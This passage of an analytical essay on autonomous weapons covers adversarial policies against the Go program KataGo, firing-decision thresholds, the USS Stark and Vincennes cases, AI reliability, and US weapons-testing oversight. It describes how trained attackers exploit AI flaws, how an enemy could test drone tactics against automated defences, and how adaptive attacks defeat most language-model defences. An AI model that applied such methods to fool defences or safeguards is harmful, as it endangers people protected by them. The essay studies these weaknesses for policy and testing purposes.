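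| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 version did worse than its predecessor, but it faced a different attacker, so the extra training did not necessarily harm it. The figure in the last row is high because the researchers trained the transformer only briefly. That result shows that the flaw does not depend on convolutional networks, but it is weak evidence of how many resources an attack on a fully trained transformer would take.

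The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the arms-race program when that program searched 512 positions won only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. But the arms race also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, and the original version beat the hardened one in 66 per cent of games when both searched the same number of positions.

Every defence failed because it covered only the rings the program had met in training, and there are far too many kinds of ring to cover them all. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu points out that rings differ in size, the space inside them, the state of the trapped group and much else. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so self-play provides few examples. *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion, suggests that KataGo had learned a simple method of judging groups that works in more than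 99.9 per cent of positions, so there was little pressure to learn a better one.

Searching further ahead corrects some flaws more easily than others. The attacker that beat the December 2023 version 91 per cent of the time made KataGo give away two stones that it expected to win back, although a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture. Wu explains that this mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a longer search finds it more easily. Pelrine could reproduce this attack against the network's first choices, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes it as hard for people to carry out once KataGo searches more.

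### Later work

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have produced a Go program that newly trained attackers cannot beat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the original attacker's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent, in games that began from 24 positions with rings of stones. The study did not train a new attacker against its network, which is the test the earlier defences failed.

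Results from smaller games are more mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained new attackers against successive versions of a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and the attackers won less and less as the program gained experience. In one of the board-game tests in *GARIP* (2026), a new attacker won only about a quarter of its games against a program trained by plain self-play. But *When Actions Disappear* (2026) let an attacker remove some of a program's options in simplified forms of poker. In one form, the program's average score fell from −0.06 to −1.9, and the defences the study tried helped little. Self-play can evidently produce programs that are hard to exploit in small games, where training covers more of the possible situations than it could on a battlefield.

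### From Go to weapons

The attackers in these experiments had advantages that an enemy rarely gets. They could play an exact copy of the victim as often as they liked, with no penalty for losing. An enemy who experiments on a real air defence loses a drone or a crew each time. The attackers also had low success rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so an attacker trained on one program would probably do poorly against another.

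Pelrine's wins weaken that last point. Once people understood why the attack worked, they could use it against programs the attacker had never played. An enemy might therefore need access to only one system, or a reasonable imitation, to learn a tactic that works against several.

Armies can get such access. Transponders recovered from MiGs made Combat Tree possible, and an autonomous weapon that crashes or fails to explode can also fall into enemy hands. Gleave and colleagues note that engineers usually test a safety-critical system and then freeze it, so a captured copy would behave like the ones still in service until the next update. Designers can encrypt the software or make it erase itself, but an enemy can still show a locked weapon targets and see how it reacts. In 2018 EFF, an American digital-rights group, warned that systems trained by trial and reward were particularly unpredictable.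 It also advised armed forces to avoid machine learning that an enemy can feed with inputs, partly because of model stealing, in which an attacker reconstructs a program.

Repeated raids are a slower way to practise, but an enemy can use them to check a promising tactic with few losses. Suppose 10 per cent of drones normally get past a defence, and a new flight pattern would get 70 per cent past. The enemy sends ten drones on the new pattern and adopts it if at least four get through. A pattern that good would pass this test 99 per cent of the time, and one no better than usual would pass about 1 per cent of the time. Russia launched enough drones in October 2026 for over 800 such tests. Searching at random among millions of patterns would still take far too many drones, so an enemy would need a simulator to find candidates. The simulator would have to resemble the real defence closely enough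 that flaws found in the simulator also exist in the real defence.

War is also less regular than Go, where both sides see the whole board and every stone stays where a player puts it. Weather, faulty sensors and other units would spoil many finely tuned tricks. But these attacks do not depend on perfect information. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) studies them in settings where each player sees only part of the scene, and *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) adapted the method to a financial market with unpredictable prices, though both used simulations. Irregularity can also help the attacker by giving him more ways to act and more situations that the weapon's training did not include. In the robot experiments, victims were much harder to beat when their opponents had simpler bodies and so fewer ways to present themselves.

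Partial control may also be enough for an attacker. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) gives the example of an attacker who has no direct access to an air-traffic control system but can fly a commercial drone to interfere with the system's radar. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, lists manipulation through behaviour among the ways an enemy could exploit reliance on autonomous weapons.

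The Go results apply most directly to future weapons that learn to manoeuvre or choose targets by fighting simulated opponents. Such a weapon could have a high win rate against good opponents in tests and still lose nearly every time to a simple tactic. The comparison is weakest for weapons that do not learn their tactics, such as Patriot and most of Ukraine's self-steering drones. For these, the record of decoys and jamming is better evidence.

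The weapon's owner does have one advantage over the enemy, unlimited practice against the real software. He can train his own attackers and fix the weaknesses they find before the weapon is used. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little computing, and that in their arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Training against its own attackers would make a force's weapons harder to fool, but the force would have to repeat the training after each update and could not be sure that the enemy had not found a different trick.

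## When accuracy is worth more than speed

Decoys, jamming and enemy tricks all make a force less sure of what it is shooting at. How sure it needs to be depends on the cost of its two possible mistakes. It can hit a friend or bystander, at a cost Cf, or leave an enemy unengaged, at a cost Cm. If p is the probability that an object is hostile, firing costs (1 − p) × Cf on average and holding fire costs p × Cm. Firing is therefore the better choice when

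p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

A force should fire when the probability that a target is hostile exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If shooting a target that isn't hostile is as bad as sparing one that is, the threshold is 0.5. If the wrong kill is nine times worse, the threshold is 0.9. For the doubtful Patriot shot at a missile threatening a crowded camp, the threshold was only 0.02, because the missile would have killed 50 times as many people as a mistaken shot.

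Kill probability does not appear in the formula because a weapon that often misses enemies also often misses friends, but it matters once ammunition is scarce. If each shot costs A and has kill probability k, the threshold becomes (Cf + A/k) / (Cf + Cm). Suppose Cf and Cm, the costs of the two mistakes, are both 10 and an interceptor costs 1. The threshold is then 0.56 when k is 0.9, 0.6 when k is 0.5, and 1 when k is 0.1. At a threshold of 1, firing gains nothing even if the target is certainly an enemy.

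### What another second is worth

The probability p changes as sensors collect more evidence, so a crew also has to decide when to stop looking. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, solved this problem for munitions testing in 1943. His sequential test keeps a running score. Each observation adds the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability if the object is an enemy and its probability if the object is a friend. An observation ten times as likely from an enemy adds 2.3, and one ten times as likely from a friend subtracts 2.3. The crew fires when the score reaches an upper limit, lets the object go when it reaches a lower one, and otherwise keeps watching.

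Suppose each radar reading is right 70 per cent of the time. Wald's test then amounts to waiting until one answer leads the other by a set number of readings. With a lead of three, the crew is wrong 7 per cent of the time and needs 6.4 readings on average. With a lead of six, the figures are 0.6 per cent and 14.8 readings, and with a lead of nine they are 0.05 per cent and 22.5. Each increase of three in the lead takes about eight more readings and cuts the error rate roughly twelvefold.

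More generally, if friends and enemies are equally common and e is the acceptable chance of mistaking one for the other, the test needs about (1 − 2e) × ln((1 − e) / e) units of evidence on average. For illustration, the last two columns below assume that the sensors supply half a unit a second and that the object is a jet flying at 600 knots.

| Chance of error | Average evidence needed | Time | Distance the jet covers |
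|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 units | 3.5 seconds | 0.6 nautical miles |
| 1% | 4.5 units | 9 seconds | 1.5 nautical miles |
| 0.1% | 6.9 units | 14 seconds | 2.3 nautical miles |
| 0.01% | 9.2 units | 18 seconds | 3.1 nautical miles |

Each tenfold cut in errors takes about five more seconds, and a ship watching a jet 40 miles away has plenty of time for that. A commander also doesn't need to know exactly how bad each mistake would be. If he thinks a wrong kill is nine times worse than failing to shoot an attacker, and it is really eighteen times worse, he should be 95% sure the target is hostile before firing instead of 90%. Reaching that higher threshold takes less than a second and a half of extra watching.

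Taking more time improves accuracy only while the sensors supply new evidence. If one friendly aircraft in 100 has a broken transponder, a crew that queries each aircraft a thousand times will still get no reply from that one. Likewise, more readings from a misaligned radar won't correct its error, and a second battery won't catch a mistake caused by a fault it shares with the first.

How strongly a pilot's manoeuvres suggest an attack depends on which other explanations are considered. In January 1989, two US Navy F-14s met two Libyan MiG-23s and turned away from them five times. Each time, the MiGs turned back towards them, and the F-14s eventually shot both down, according to a 1989 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers. If a harmless pilot would have turned towards the F-14s half the time by chance, and an attacker always, five turns are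 32 times as likely from an attacker, or 3.5 units of evidence. But a pilot with orders to shadow the Americans would also have turned every time, so the five turns don't help distinguish him from an attacker.

Waiting is also risky, because the enemy may strike first. Suppose firing on a friend and holding fire against an enemy are equally bad, and an object is 70 per cent likely to be hostile. Firing at once is wrong 30 per cent of the time. One more look that is right nine times in ten cuts this to 10 per cent. Waiting for it is worthwhile unless an enemy would have at least about a one-in-three chance of striking in the meantime. A look that is right only six times in ten would not help, because even if it indicated a friend, the object would still be 61 per cent likely to be hostile and the crew would fire anyway.

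### The last mile

Close-in ship defence is the strongest case for automatic mode. The Phalanx gun fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. An Exocet anti-ship missile flies at about 600 miles an hour, so it covers that mile in about six seconds. If an officer took ten seconds to approve a shot, the missile would already have hit.

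The evidence that a target is hostile is also unusually good, because few friendly aircraft fly just above the waves, straight at a warship, at 600 miles an hour. The gun's short range limits how many friendly forces it can hit. But some friendly aircraft do fly that way, and captains have kept the gun out of automatic mode for that reason.

### USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the US frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf. Thirty-seven sailors died, and the ship never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released his minute-by-minute findings.

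Stark's radar picked up the jet at 20:58, eleven minutes before the first missile hit. The crew already knew from a US radar plane that it was Iraqi. At 21:03, when it was 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked to send a radio warning, but the lieutenant in charge of the ship's weapons told him to wait. The lieutenant expected the jet to fly past, and the crew prepared to collect data for a routine report. At 21:05 the jet turned towards the ship, but nobody noticed until the lieutenant saw the change of course about two minutes later, roughly when the pilot fired his first missile. The crew sent two radio warnings at 21:08, as the pilot fired his second missile. Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout, and its operator had left for the toilet at 20:50.

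The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew had only a few seconds to respond after a lookout saw the missile. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said the crew normally kept Phalanx out of automatic mode because it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He said they were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit.

According to an analysis the U.S. Naval Institute published in 1988, Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had put it in automatic mode and turned the ship. The missiles came from near the edge of the gun's field of fire and may have approached through its blind zone. The gun also had a wiring fault that sometimes made it fail a test, according to the U.S. Navy, and the crew had not fired it in practice since March. Automatic mode would therefore have improved Stark's chance of stopping the missiles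 but not guaranteed it.

The attack on Stark is weaker evidence for firing quickly at aircraft than it may seem. Iraqi jets had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. Before the jet turned, the chance that it would attack Stark was probably well under 1 per cent. Even if only the lives of one Iraqi pilot and 37 sailors were at stake, shooting it down on first contact would have been justified only if that chance exceeded 2.6 per cent. Iraq was also close to being an ally, which was a further reason not to shoot.

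But Stark's crew had time to collect more evidence. Three days earlier, the destroyer Coontz had met an Iraqi Mirage in similar circumstances. When the jet came within 39 miles, the crew radioed it, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the launchers for radar-confusing chaff. The jet never turned towards the ship. Coontz's crew had prepared quickly, and every step was reversible. Stark's crew could also have aimed the ship's fire-control radar at the jet, which the pilot could not have ignored, according to the 1988 article.

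Unreliable equipment also helped slow the crew down. The operator of Stark's electronic warning system had turned off its missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him. The analysis could not establish whether the system detected the Exocets, but many false warnings had made the alarm useless before the attack.

Sharp's report concluded that the ship's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy reprimanded Brindel and the lieutenant, and that both left the service.

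### From Stark to Vincennes

The attack on the USS Stark led to revised rules of engagement for commanders in the Gulf. According to Admiral Crowe, the rules stressed that captains did not have to be shot at before responding. The attack made captains more concerned about leaving an enemy unengaged, so they needed less certainty before firing.

Fourteen months after the attack on Stark, the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Admiral Fogarty's inquiry, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, lists "The Stark incident" among 16 main reasons for Captain Rogers's decision to fire. Fogarty also included the thought of Stark among the human factors that affected people differently under pressure.

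Other accounts emphasize different causes. Cox (2018), the Navy's official historian, does not mention Stark in *The Fog of War*. He notes that President Reagan had loosened the rules further in April 1988, letting US ships attack Iranian warships that were attacking neutral vessels. He also describes Rogers as particularly aggressive and notes that Vincennes entered Iranian waters against standing orders. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate Sides, also blamed Rogers's aggressiveness, according to a U.S. Naval Institute case study.

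Carlson's decision suggests that the attack on Stark did not make the shootdown inevitable. He commanded a frigate of the same class as Stark, under the revised rules, and saw the same aircraft. He aimed his missile radar at it, which he expected would make a military pilot react, but the aircraft did not. It was also climbing steadily and emitting no fighter radar signals, so he judged that it was an airliner.

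A higher threshold might not have saved the airliner either, because some of Rogers's crew were sure it was an F-14. A crew that puts p at 0.99 will fire under any lower threshold. The attack on Stark probably made captains less willing to wait when in doubt, but the mistake on Vincennes began with an estimate of p that was far too high.

### What decides it

The threshold and the value of waiting depend on five conditions.

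| Condition | Favours firing quickly | Favours waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of friends | Almost everything in view is hostile | Friends or airliners far outnumber enemies |
| Time available | The enemy will strike before the next useful observation | Sensors are still supplying new evidence |
| Ammunition | There are more interceptors than targets | A wasted shot leaves a later target unopposed |
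| Undoing an error | Nothing else can stop an enemy that gets through | Another weapon can still stop it later, but a wrong kill is final |
| Enemy learning | The enemy has no chance to try again | The enemy can test the response and come back with bait |

If there is too little time for any useful look, waiting adds no information, whatever the other four conditions are. Those four can then determine only whether the weapon should fire or hold by default.

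Suppose ten ballistic missiles and one friendly aircraft approach a crowded base. Before a sensor identifies it, each object is 91 per cent likely to be a missile. With the Patriot threshold of 2 per cent, the battery should fire unless it receives evidence at least 500 times as likely to come from a friend as from a missile. A valid encrypted IFF reply is probably that strong, so the battery should run in automatic mode but be blocked from firing at anything that sends one. People can choose this setting before the raid, when they have time to think, instead of approving each shot in seconds. They must then keep track of the setting, which the officers near Karbala apparently failed to do.

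If a raid includes enough decoys to exhaust the battery's interceptors, the battery should sort the decoys from the real threats before firing. Software has to do the sorting because people would be too slow.

Suppose one attacker is hidden among 99 friendly aircraft and airliners, and a wrong kill is nine times as bad as a missed enemy. To reach the threshold of 0.9, the crew needs evidence 891 times as likely from an attacker as from a friend, or 6.8 units. At half a unit a second, a real attacker would supply that in about 14 seconds, during which a jet at 600 knots would cover 2.3 nautical miles. If the sensors work, the crew can be accurate with only this short delay, and firing sooner would lose much of that accuracy to save a few seconds.

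Armed forces can also arrange for better evidence in advance. After the Vincennes case, Fogarty proposed telling Iran that US ships would treat any aircraft crossing the Gulf above 25,000 feet as harmless. Altitude is easy to measure, so a crew could then have recognised most airliners quickly. General Crist preferred to handle such matters through international aviation channels. An enemy who learned such a rule could exploit it by flying at 26,000 feet. Fogarty also wanted live missile exercises in which some incoming drones flew like airliners and used airliner identification codes, so that crews would practise holding fire.

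In a crisis before war, a ship's crew may know what an aircraft is but not what its pilot intends, as happened on the Stark. In 1981, on the first day of a US naval exercise off Libya, American fighters made about 30 interceptions of more than 100 Libyan fighters. All the Libyans showed signs of hostile intent, according to the 1989 article, but the Americans held their fire. The next day two Libyan jets fired, and US fighters shot them down. If the Americans had been required to fire at apparent hostile intent, they could have started dozens of fights in a single day.

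A wrong kill in a crisis could start a war. If that risk makes it 99 times as bad as leaving one enemy unengaged, the threshold is 0.99. However, the think tank CNAS, where Scharre worked, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare because policymakers usually have to authorise them, although incidents can still escalate a crisis (CNAS, 2024). Neither the attack on the Stark nor the destruction of the Iranian airliner led to open war between the countries involved. But the United States and Iraq both had strong reasons to avoid war, and two alerted rivals might not be as restrained.

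The case for speed is stronger when the first salvo could disarm the defender, as in Hughes's model of fleets, because a captain who waits for certainty may lose every ship before firing. But a missile already in flight is much clearer evidence of intent than an aircraft's course. According to the 1989 article, no rule can specify in advance exactly when a commander may fire, except after the other side has fired. A weapon in automatic mode has to follow a rule set in advance, so during a crisis it is best limited to incoming missiles, with people deciding whether to fire on the aircraft and ships that might launch them.

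## Whether more reliable AI removes the trade-off

How long a crew should watch an object before firing depends on how fast its sensors supply evidence, and sensors and software improve every year. In the earlier illustration, a crew that accepted one error in 100 needed about nine seconds to identify a jet. If better equipment supplied evidence twice as fast, the crew could be equally accurate in four and a half seconds, or watch for nine and make only one error in 10,000. Optimists expect machines to improve so much in both speed and accuracy that commanders will no longer have to choose between them.

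### The comparison with human error

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics hold these weapons to the wrong standard. In his view, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat if it can prove that the weapon would obey the laws of war there at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks machines may outperform people in the air and at sea in the near future, but that in close urban fighting this may take decades or never happen.

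Heller doubts that soldiers can improve much, because fear, noise and exhaustion distort their judgement and no exercise can realistically reproduce the fear of death. A machine has no fear and can train without sleeping. He also points out that the laws of war mostly depend on things a sensor can detect, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag. He accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as children playing with toy guns.

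Self-driving cars offer some of the best evidence that a machine can beat people at a fast and dangerous task. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the researchers estimated for human drivers on similar roads. The researchers worked for the company, but the difference is large. Unlike autonomous weapons in war, though, the cars don't face opponents who study their software for ways to make them fail.

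Public comparisons of people and AI at identifying military targets are scarce, and people did better in the best-known one. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images, was correct about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has probably improved since then, but an enemy can choose to attack in conditions that reduce its accuracy, such as snow.

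Two scholars of military ethics, Schwarz and Renic, object that Heller relied on companies' own figures. One company claimed 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects. Another claimed nearly 95 per cent certainty in a promotional video for a scanner that looks for hidden guns in places such as shopping malls. Even if both figures are right, an error rate of 5 per cent among 99 friendly aircraft and one attacker would produce about five false alarms for each real one. Schwarz and Renic also call the belief that machines will one day outperform soldiers morally "an article of faith". Neither side has data on how future machines will perform, so that part of the dispute rests on argument alone.

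Marta Bo, another critic, raises a harder problem, the lack of good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets. Heller answers that psychologists have studied decisions under pressure and that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot. Those studies show that people make many mistakes, but not how often a cruiser's crew would mistake a jet for a missile at night. A state would have to measure how often its crews make such errors before it could prove that its machine does better.

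### Average skill and reliability

AI's reliability may be improving about as fast as its average performance, contrary to what many critics suspect, though the evidence comes mostly from language models. METR, a research organisation, times how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, these were 59 minutes and about 15 minutes. Both lengths had been doubling at a similar pace since 2019, so the ratio between them was not growing.

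Late in 2025, METR tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that it could complete tasks 4 hours 49 minutes long half the time, but tasks only 27 minutes long four times in five. The ratio between the two lengths had grown from about four to almost eleven. But one model is weak evidence, and METR thought the longer figure could be anywhere from under two hours to over twenty. METR has since revised its estimates, and newer models can handle much longer tasks. The measurements show that reliability lags behind average skill, but they don't clearly show that the gap is growing.

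Results on long software tasks are weak evidence about target recognition. A long software task has many steps at which a model can go wrong, whereas recognising a vehicle is a single judgement that takes a person a second or two. An 80% success rate would also be far too low a standard for a weapon with friendly forces in range.

Average scores can also hide how a system fails. An AI agent that completes 80 per cent of its tasks may fail the same fifth of them every time, or it may fail every task one time in five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates these cases by giving an agent the same task repeatedly. It measures whether the result is the same each time, whether the agent takes similar steps, and how much the computing cost varies. In tests of 14 models, recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

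Consistency is not enough to make a weapon safe. Most image-recognition software always gives the same answer for the same picture, so it would score perfectly on consistency even if it always mistook a certain friendly truck for a tank. The study is more relevant to AI agents that plan strikes or recommend targets, like those in Hegseth's kill-chain project. If operators run an agent twice and it recommends a target only once, they learn that the evidence is thin, but the extra run takes time.

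### Whether larger models resist attack

Larger image-recognition models are better at classifying deliberately altered pictures, but with diminishing returns. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues built a model that classified 74 per cent of altered pictures correctly, and projected that accuracy would level off at about 90 per cent as models grew.

Nikolaus Howe and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger language models were modestly harder to fool on most tasks, though not reliably. Even the large ones remained easy to fool without special training against attacks. Such training helped much more than size alone, and larger models that received it coped better with unfamiliar attacks. When attackers and defenders both used more computing power, attackers gained an advantage in some settings and neither side did in others.

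Published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them. In late 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences for language models, using attacks tailored to each one. Most of the defences had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests, but the tailored attacks beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

Giving a model more time helps make it more reliable. OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that their reasoning models usually became harder to trick as they spent longer on a problem. In many cases attacks almost stopped working, although a few kinds still succeeded. KataGo, the Go program, also lost less often when it searched for longer. Some of the improvement in reliability therefore depends on extra seconds that a weapon under attack may not have.

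These measurements come from text, small images and games. There seems to be no public trial of whether larger target-recognition models are harder for an army to fool with camouflage, decoys or jamming.

### Spending the gain on speed

Even if the technology improves as much as optimists hope, commanders may use most of the improvement to fire sooner. This is partly sensible. Suppose the commander in the nine-second example had balanced the harm from delay against the harm from errors, and then received sensors that were twice as good. His best choice would be to fire after a little over five seconds on average, with about half the old error rate.

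With the new sensors, the crew could judge 1.7 times as many objects an hour, so in a crowded sky its mistakes per hour would fall by less than a fifth. If the enemy then halved the flow of evidence and the crew kept to its five-second pace, the error rate would rise to about 5 per cent, five times the rate with the old sensors.

Some evidence suggests that armed forces use improvements in AI to work faster. One American officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. Schwarz and Renic cite the figure of 80 as a sign that speed and volume come first. At that rate, the share of wrong approvals would have to fall by more than 60 per cent to keep the number of wrong approvals per hour the same. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine also expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations". Nobody has measured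 whether rivals would push each other to use every improvement this way, so the question is still disputed.

### Proving a low error rate

A state that claims its weapon rarely attacks friendly forces has to support the claim with tests, and it takes many tests to show that errors are rare. Suppose a weapon has a probability p of attacking a friendly aircraft it meets. The chance that it makes no such mistake in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no mistakes in n trials, they can reject any p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, which is the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate after n trials without a failure.

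Testers need about 60,000 trials without a failure to show an error rate below one in 20,000, roughly the rate of the Patriot shootdowns per sortie in 2003. Any failure raises the number of trials needed.

| Friendly aircraft attacked during the tests | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 126,000 |
| 3 | 155,000 |

A weapon also has to be much more reliable than the standard requires to have a good chance of passing the test. One with a true error rate of exactly one in 20,000 would complete 60,000 trials without an error only 5 per cent of the time. At one in 100,000 it would pass 55 per cent of the time, and at one in a million 94 per cent.

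Heller's comparison needs even more data. Suppose crews attack one friendly aircraft in 20,000 and a machine attacks half as many. A standard trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would need about 940,000 contacts each for the machine and the crews. Software could work through them quickly, but crews judging ten contacts an hour would need 94,000 hours. Testers could choose difficult contacts instead. If crews were wrong about one in 50 of those, about 2,400 contacts each would be enough, but the result would depend on which contacts the testers chose.

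The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions the weapon will face in war. A thousand pictures of one jet on one flight are closer to one independent trial than to a thousand. Trials in good weather can't rule out a fault that appears only in smoke or under jamming, no matter how many the weapon passes.

Updates make the problem worse. Changing the colours on a display leaves earlier tests valid, but retraining a neural network can change its answer to any input, so testers may have to start counting clean trials again. If engineers retrained a weapon's software every month, testers would need 2,000 clean trials a day, more than live flights could supply. Even if Patriot had hit no friendly aircraft in the 41,000 sorties of 2003, testers could have concluded only that the rate was below about one in 13,700. Recorded radar tracks are easier to reuse, but once engineers have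 corrected a program's mistakes on a set of recordings, good results on those recordings are much weaker evidence.

In September 2026 Hegseth ordered the services not to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless "a material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov. A clearance from one service now counts for the others, and officials must give interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Safety reviews are only one kind of check, but if officials decide that retraining a model is not a material change, the services don't have to repeat the review.

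### Weapons testing in the United States

Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum error rate. Its 2023 version, the latest confirmed, requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" who use countermeasures, and further tests after software changes to check that safety features still work. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose Pentagon office is independent of the armed services, must evaluate whether the autonomous weapons it oversees meet the standards.

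The directive's categories affect what these tests can show. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the Pentagon does not say how tightly an operator must define a group. If drones fly towards a formation of tanks that scatters before they arrive, it is unclear whether they may then search the area for single tanks. Some weapons, such as Anduril's Altius drones, could pick and attack targets alone, but operators reportedly still approve each attack. If a commander later dropped that approval, tests in which people had made the final choice would not show how often the drone chose wrongly by itself.

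In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The office had 94 people at the time, so the order roughly halved it. Critics quote a steeper cut, from 126 civilians to 30, but that counts authorised posts, some of which must have been vacant. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The armed services still have their own test teams.

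The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined oversight of weapons testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the main figures. For several years, the Pentagon's testing office oversaw between 237 and 266 programmes. The number then fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons.

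Remaining staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that they were short of expertise in electronic warfare. This is a serious gap for guided and autonomous weapons, since jamming ruined Excalibur's accuracy within months. GAO said the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The auditors identified a risk but did not report a case in which the cuts had let a faulty weapon reach troops. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, and the office was reviewing its workload in June 2026, according to GAO (2026).

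Outsiders can now check less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that requires a military identity card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026). The Pentagon said that foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is reasonable, but Heller puts the burden of proof on the state, and the public cannot judge evidence it cannot see. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation. The law requires the office to publish the reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

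The Pentagon plans to rely more on trials of autonomous weapons by the units that will use them. The leaders of Project Agincourt, its autonomous warfare programme, wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems to expand and which to cut. They gave no start date for operational testing, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions are good for comparing hit rates, but 500 engagements without a wrong target would show only that the error rate is probably below one in 170. Combat provides more engagements, though often nobody can check afterwards what a drone hit.

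A Senate committee's bill would create a robotics command with authority over its own operational tests, according to the National Law Review. The command would know its weapons well, but it would also be judging systems it wanted to use.

Other officials have pushed for better testing. In December 2025, GAO recommended involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly during development, an approach that would suit software that changes often. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. In his June memorandum, Trump asked for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days and for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

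The same month, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing US troops. He also warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents involving hastily fielded systems, because the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an incident.

### What would show the trade-off closing

The trade-off disappears for a particular weapon when watching for another second no longer improves its decisions enough to matter. Testers could measure this by giving software and crews the same recorded contacts with limits of one, five and ten seconds. If the software made as few mistakes in one second as in ten, and fewer than crews made in any of those times, there would be no benefit in waiting for a better look or a human opinion. The result would have to hold in the worst conditions, such as snow, jamming and a broken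 IFF system, as well as on average.

The weapon would also have to withstand attempts to fool it. Independent testers with a copy of the software, real decoys and several months to practise should fail to find a cheap trick that works, and should fail again after the next update. In war, its performance would need to stay steady long after the enemy first captured one of the weapons.

Ballistic missile defence may meet these tests first, because a ballistic missile's speed and path are hard to confuse with an aircraft's when the radar works properly. Recognising hostile intent is harder. Better sensors could have detected the Iraqi pilot's turn towards the Stark at once, and a good program might have treated it as a warning, but before he turned, almost nothing distinguished him from the pilots who had flown past on earlier missions.
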